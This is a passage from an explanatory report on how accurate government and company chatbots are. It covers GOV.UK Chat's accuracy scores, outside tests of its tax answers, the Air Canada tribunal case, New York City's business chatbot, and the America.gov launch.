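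After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. About one in five still did not, even after clicking through an explanation of the risk. GDS says understanding was much higher than in earlier tests, but it had also changed how it asked the question. It does not give the earlier figure, the wording of either question or the number of participants, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

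GDS does not report whether the messages led people to catch more errors. The experiments on warnings measured this more directly, but people did not have to click through those warnings.

GDS presented hallucination as a limitation of all generative AI so that people would not think it was specific to GOV.UK Chat. That description is accurate, but it leaves out how often this chatbot is wrong and on which subjects. In a comment on the post, a reader from Wirral Council asked why an organization would use a tool that could undermine credibility it had spent years building. GDS replied that accuracy had improved consistently since 2023.

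### What an accuracy score of 90% means

The next pilot opened on the website in November 2024. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that this version used GPT-4o and that GDS linked to it from 30 pages for businesses. GDS later switched to Anthropic models. Its transparency record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the model for a four-week test in the GOV.UK app in 2025.

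The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026) reports that the chatbot's answers were 90% accurate across all topics, up from 76% in its earliest benchmark. Some of the improvement came from better models and from changes to how the system searches GOV.UK, interprets questions and instructs the model.

Subject experts and automated tools grade the answers. According to GDS, an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that fail address only part of the question. An answer can therefore fail without containing anything false, so the 10% is not a hallucination rate.

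People asked about 26,000 questions in the two pilots. At 90% accuracy, about 2,600 of the answers would be inaccurate, compared with about 6,200 at 76%. GDS has not published what share of the inaccurate answers were merely incomplete, but if we assume three quarters, about 650 of the 2,600 would contain something false. These figures are only illustrative, because nearly nine in ten of the questions came from the earlier website pilot, when the chatbot may have been less accurate.

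GDS can separate the two kinds of failure. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists factual accuracy and factual completeness among the six criteria GDS uses to evaluate the chatbot. Publishing both scores would show how often the chatbot gives false information. GDS also says the chatbot deliberately gives partial answers when GOV.UK doesn't contain a complete one, and it is unclear how the 90% figure counts these.

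The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If its 90% accuracy score covers only the questions it answers, about 79% of the questions in scope would get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). This may still be a good result for a service that covers topics as varied as visas and childcare. GDS reports that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but the March account gives no figures for the comparison.

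User satisfaction did not clearly rise with accuracy. In the 2023 pilot, just under 65% of survey respondents were satisfied, compared with 64% in the app pilot. The app figure comes from only 45 responses, so satisfaction could have changed by more than 10 points in either direction. Slower answers may also have offset the gain in accuracy, since people in GDS's tests were more satisfied when answers came faster. But satisfaction would also stay flat if many users could not tell an accurate answer from an inaccurate one.

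### The public launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made GOV.UK Chat available to all users of the GOV.UK app on March 26, 2026, without publicity, and officially launched it on May 14. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS reported it was performing as well as in the recent pilot.

The table shows how much experience people had with each version. The last column is calculated from the others.

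| Version | People | Questions | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website pilot | 10,136 | 23,838 | 2.4 |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 4.2 |
| App, first weeks of public access in 2026 | 7,800 | 15,000 | 1.9 |

People who ask only two questions can learn very little about a chatbot's accuracy. If each answer has a 90% chance of being accurate, 81% of these people will get two accurate answers (0.9 × 0.9). If we also assume, plausibly, that users notice 30% of inaccurate answers, only about 6% will notice an error. The rest must judge the chatbot by other things, such as the crown logo, the warning or their experience of the GOV.UK website. Institutional framing could therefore matter more for an official chatbot that people consult occasionally than for one they use every day.

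The Government Digital Service's (GDS) *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three screens that introduce the chatbot in the app. They cover the chatbot's purpose, the fact that AI can make mistakes and people should check the sources, and how GDS uses their data. In the chat itself, the designers condensed three introductory messages from the website version into one. They also removed the avatar from beside each message, but still intended the design to look distinct from the rest of GOV.UK.

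A shorter introduction may hold people's attention better, or it may leave out something they needed. GDS's account of the new design does not include a repeat of the test in which just under 80% understood the risk. According to the account, users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected a government chatbot to be. The government brand may therefore raise people's expectations of accuracy while lowering their expectations of capability.

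The publicity for GOV.UK Chat was less cautious than the app. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* quotes a description of the tool as giving "instant, clear and reliable answers", while the official user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat*, calls it experimental and tells people to double-check its answers. Someone who has seen only the publicity would have little reason to check them.

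GDS still plans to bring the chatbot to the GOV.UK website, where many more people would come across it. In December 2025, *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) announced that the website release would follow the app release, and in March 2026 GDS expected to start testing ways to do this later that year. In August, it was working on helping people ask their first question, especially those with little experience of AI, who may also most need to learn that a government chatbot can be wrong.

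### Tax questions from outside the government

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British organization that helps people on low incomes with tax, tested the chatbot in May 2026 with a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers:

| Question | The chatbot's answer | LITRG's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone with £5,000 in bank interest need to file a tax return? | This is below the £10,000 threshold for savings income, but other factors could require a return | Correct and useful |
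| Is capital gains tax due if someone gives a house to their sister? | No capital gains tax would arise | Wrong, because tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due |
| Does someone with a £33,000 pension have to repay their winter fuel payment? | No, though they should check whether their income is over the threshold | Potentially misleading, because other income could take them over the £35,000 limit |

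The third answer shows why an incomplete answer can be as risky as an invented one. A pensioner with £5,000 in rental income would be over the limit, but might stop reading after the confident "No". That first sentence doesn't look made up, and the pensioner may not know that the rent matters. If a survey asked whether the chatbot invents facts, the pensioner could truthfully say they had never noticed it doing so.

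The Times found a similar omission, according to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*. It asked what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. There is a £100,000 limit on adjusted net income, so they would be right at the edge of it. The conclusion might have been correct, but the explanation would not have warned them that another pay rise could make them ineligible.

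LITRG found the chatbot less accurate on tax than the official figure of 90%, but it did not publish its own figure and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by the same LITRG officer, also calls the testing "more limited". It adds that the chatbot uses general guidance rather than the tax authority's more detailed manuals, which could explain some omissions in its answers.

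Both assessments could be right if the chatbot is less accurate on tax than on other subjects. In a hypothetical case where a quarter of all questions are about tax, and the chatbot gets 75% of those and 95% of the others right, its overall accuracy is 90%. Tax was one of the subjects people asked about most after the March release, so a weakness there would affect many users. GDS could show whether there is one by publishing its scores by topic.

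LITRG advises people to read the whole answer, follow the links and keep screenshots. It also reminds taxpayers that they are responsible for complying with the tax rules even if the chatbot misled them.

### An airline's responsibility for its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer to a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt booked flights at full price, applied for the reduction within a week, and did not get it.

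The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned roughly what the reduced fare would be, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about applying afterwards. Moffatt did not discover the error even after speaking to an employee, because the conversation was about the price.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its site. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's site is accurate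 and another is not. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, Moffatt's trust in the chatbot was justified, though not accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision is a limited guide to other chatbots. The airline owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, a kind of relationship that government websites do not usually have with their readers. The decision mentions no warning beside the chat, so it leaves open whether one would have protected the airline. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the exchange took place before ChatGPT's public release, so the false answer may have come from a badly written script rather than a language model.

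Moffatt's case also became public only because the airline refused to pay. Customers who received the same answer but never applied for a refund would not have learned that it was wrong. Legal cases therefore can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, although they can show how much an error cost someone.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City's chatbot gave business owners advice that would have led them to break the law. It was already doing so when Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government." The Markup reported his remark in *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

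The city had released the chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI service, in the fall of 2023. Its press release promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). When the two news organizations tested the chatbot together, it told them that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, all of which were illegal in New York.

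After the reports, the city added a notice that users should double-check answers and not treat them as legal advice. It later required visitors to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. The city also improved some answers and appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would answer.

New York City's technology office said the city's chatbot was over 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, disputed that figure in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The Comptroller recalculated the rate for August 2025 from the number of questions people had asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office's rate was higher because it had used a different count of prompts.

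The chatbot would have been unreliable even if it had rarely hallucinated. In one set of 48 questions it should have been able to answer, it failed to answer 23, including who the mayor was. When the auditors asked about trash disposal for businesses, it first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. Small changes to a question, even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also affect the response.

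The office and the auditors also disagreed about what users thought. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers with a thumbs up or down, 50 of them negatively. The office divided the negative ratings by all the answers and reported negative feedback of about 2%, while the auditors divided them by the number of ratings and got 71%. The office's method counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. But the auditors' figure can't be assumed to represent typical users either, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

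This dispute is a reason for caution about any accuracy score that an organization publishes for its own chatbot, including the 90% for GOV.UK Chat. The New York office could get a flattering result just by choosing what to count.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named shutting it down as a way to save money. By February 4, the city had replaced it with a message that its test had ended, as The Markup reported in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city still uses AI elsewhere. Donnelly (2026), in *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, describes a new AI search feature in the city's app for public services. In October, the city also proposed a rule for companies' customer-service chatbots. Companies would have to offer customers a human alternative and avoid repeatedly giving them irrelevant or incorrect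 information, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026).

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot it promotes as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Some users of GOV.UK Chat had given much the same reason for thinking that its answers could not be wrong. The day after the launch, Gounder reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the chatbot had wrongly answered some of 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other subjects.
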